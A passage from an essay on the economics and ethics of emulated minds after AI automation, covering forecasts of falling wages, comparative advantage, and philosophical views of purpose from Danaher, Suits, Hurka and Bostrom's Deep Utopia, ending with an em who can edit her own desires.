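W is land or anything else that investment can't increase, and the exponents add to 1. L, K and A again stand for labour, capital and technology, and the wage is again aY/L. If labour and capital both grow n times while land and technology stay fixed, wages change by a factor of n^(−c). With c at 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both roughly halves wages.

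A doubling of A would make up for that, so Epoch AI thinks wages may hold steady or rise for some time. In the long run, it expects technology to run into physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more machine workers lowers wages.

This forecast holds only if AI can replace people in every task, including physical ones and any that people invent later, and something essential stays scarce. Laws that protect human jobs, or customers who insist on human workers, could keep some wages up. Epoch AI guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance that they do before 2125.

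Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task where using people instead of machines sacrifices the least other output. Epoch AI accepts this but points out that the wage for that task may not buy enough food. An em would have the same problem buying the computing she needs, and perhaps a worse one, because farmland has to be converted before it can be used for AI, while any chip that runs an em could immediately run an AI worker instead. She would have to match whatever the AI's owner would pay for the chip.

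Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Patel in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that work may survive where customers value having a human involved. Patel doubted that such services could ever be a big part of the economy. Imas expects these services to keep their value partly because humans are scarce, but ems could be copied. A popular em singer could give a million private concerts on the same evening, and the price would collapse unless her clan limited its copies.

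Most ems would then have to live on investments, public money or charity. Working would hardly help, since earning 400 a year would reduce the endowment an em needs only from 80,000 to 72,000. A foundation with 80 billion could support a million ems for as long as the interest lasted. Supporting a trillion ems would take 80,000 trillion, far more than all the wealth in the world today.

This population would be very different from Hanson's billion copies of one excellent plumber. It might include rich people who had themselves scanned, and parents and spouses whose families couldn't bear to lose them. These ems could live well if they owned shares in the machine economy, with unfeeling workers supporting them as Carlsmith imagined, but they would be less secure if they depended on regular payments from a grandchild.

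### Whether losing work is a loss

On the total view, a small society of comfortable ems might be worth less than Hanson's trillions, if those trillions had good lives. Its members would escape the drudgery that made his forecast so alarming, but nothing they did would be needed.

Mathematicians have begun to face this problem. Goldsmith-Pinkham quotes Steven Strogatz, who says that most of his colleagues seem to be grieving and that many are asking, "What is the point?" Strogatz uses AI constantly and finds it a wonderful tutor. People can lose their sense of purpose even if they keep their salary and their work gets easier.

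The philosopher John Danaher treats the loss of jobs and the loss of purpose separately. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), he sets aside the question of who gets the money and argues that people have good reason to welcome the end of jobs. He develops the case in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), where he objects that employers have too much power over people and that work takes over the rest of life. Both complaints would apply strongly to Ruth the plumber, whose copies have almost no leisure.

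Danaher is more worried about what machines will do outside paid work. If they also make the discoveries, cure the sick and work out how to help the poor, people's efforts no longer do much good. On Wolf's account, that takes away many of the worthwhile things a person could devote herself to.

In 2017 Danaher hoped that people could keep contributing by integrating themselves with the technology. This would be easy for an em, who could rent a mathematics module and go back to proving theorems. But if the module found the proof, she would have contributed little more than a customer does. In Bostrom's scenario of mindless outsourcers, emulations also start by renting modules like this.

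By 2019 Danaher preferred a "virtual utopia", in which people give up competing with machines and devote themselves to games. By "virtual" he meant that the stakes are low, whether or not a computer is involved. He drew on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles (*The Grasshopper*, 1978). A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but chooses to hit it with a club. Danaher thinks players can still develop real skills, virtues and friendships.

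Suits raised the main objection himself. He thought people in a perfect world would play games, but near the end of the book he imagines them becoming unhappy once they realise that this is what they are doing. Some persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those built by computers, or that problems solved long ago need solving again. They conclude that a life spent on games is hardly worth living.

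Thomas Hurka's *Games and the Good* (2006) offers a partial defence by arguing that doing something difficult is a real achievement even if the goal is trivial, so a chess champion has something that a lottery winner doesn't. That seems right and would satisfy many objective list theorists, but it doesn't fully answer Suits's players, who wanted their efforts to be needed as well as difficult.

### Deep Utopia

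Bostrom takes the problem further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He supposes that technology has reached its limits, that politics has gone well, and that machines can do everything better than people. He calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy", and distinguishes it from "deep redundancy", which also affects what people do in their free time. People don't need to exercise if a drug makes them equally fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into their brains, and a robot might be better at bringing up their children.

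Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain. People could still have pleasure, which he believes critics dismiss too quickly. They could also have richer experiences, such as a deeper appreciation of beauty, and do things for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, which are goals taken on to have something to strive for. They could also keep their ties to other people and to traditions, and some of these would give them purposes that aren't artificial. For example, someone who promised their mother that they would tend her grave couldn't keep the promise by sending a machine.

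The em accountant from the beginning of this debate shows how the list might work. With a fund of 80,000, she can stop matching invoices and finally write the history of her home town. But a machine could write a better one before she had even started her research. She might enjoy the work anyway, or make it a rule to write without help. Her sister might also want to read about their childhood in the accountant's own words, which no machine can supply.

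The same applies to the children she wanted. A machine might be better at looking after a child, but once the child loved her in particular, nobody could replace her. This purpose would cost another 80,000 per child em, and the children would eventually need purposes of their own.

Critics can object that *Deep Utopia* assumes the hardest part. Schwitzgebel doubts that competition would ever end, and an em living on charity would still have many serious problems. Artificial purposes are another worry. If the accountant refuses help only because she decided to want a challenge, her purpose seems to have no basis. Bostrom's defenders can answer that evolution and upbringing gave us our present desires whether or not they were worth having. But a parent who feeds a hungry child is responding to the child's hunger as well as to her own wish. Nothing except her own rule requires the accountant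 to write unaided, so promises, friends and children look like better sources of purpose than rules she invents for herself.

### An em who can choose what to want

People who set themselves a challenge have to work with the desires they have. An em might be able to edit her desires, which would make it easier for her to adopt an artificial purpose but harder to keep it.

Suppose the accountant turns up her desire to write the book unaided. For a while, this purpose feels as urgent as any natural one. Then she reaches a difficult chapter and realises that she could remove the desire in a second and feel no regret, which a climber halfway up a cliff can't do. She could lock the setting so that any change needs her sister's agreement as well as her own. That would make her commitment more like a marriage, including the risk of being stuck in it after it has gone bad.

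She could instead erase her knowledge that machines write history and install the belief that the town's past would be lost without her. Suits's players had to talk themselves into a similar belief. A hedonist would not object, but by Nozick's standards she would have entered the experience machine, because she wants to save the town's past and would only seem to be saving it.

Or she could delete the wish to write and enjoy the garden. She would have no frustrated desires, but she would also have no book, and an objective list theorist would say that she had given up one of the best things in her life to avoid a disappointment. *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen, 2026) suggests the ship of Theseus as a starting point for thinking about meaning after AI. The ship's planks are replaced one at a time until people wonder whether it is the same ship. One edit to the accountant's wishes might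 not matter much, but if she replaces each wish as soon as it becomes inconvenient, it may be hard to say whether the good life she ends up with is still hers.

These choices also assume that she makes the edits herself. An em without savings depends on whoever pays for her computer, and that person might prefer her to want less. If she were content to live at a thousandth of human speed, she would cost 4 a year instead of 4,000. A donor with a limited budget could call the change a kindness, since she would feel satisfied and the money saved could support 999 others. She could refuse only if the donor kept paying the full price.
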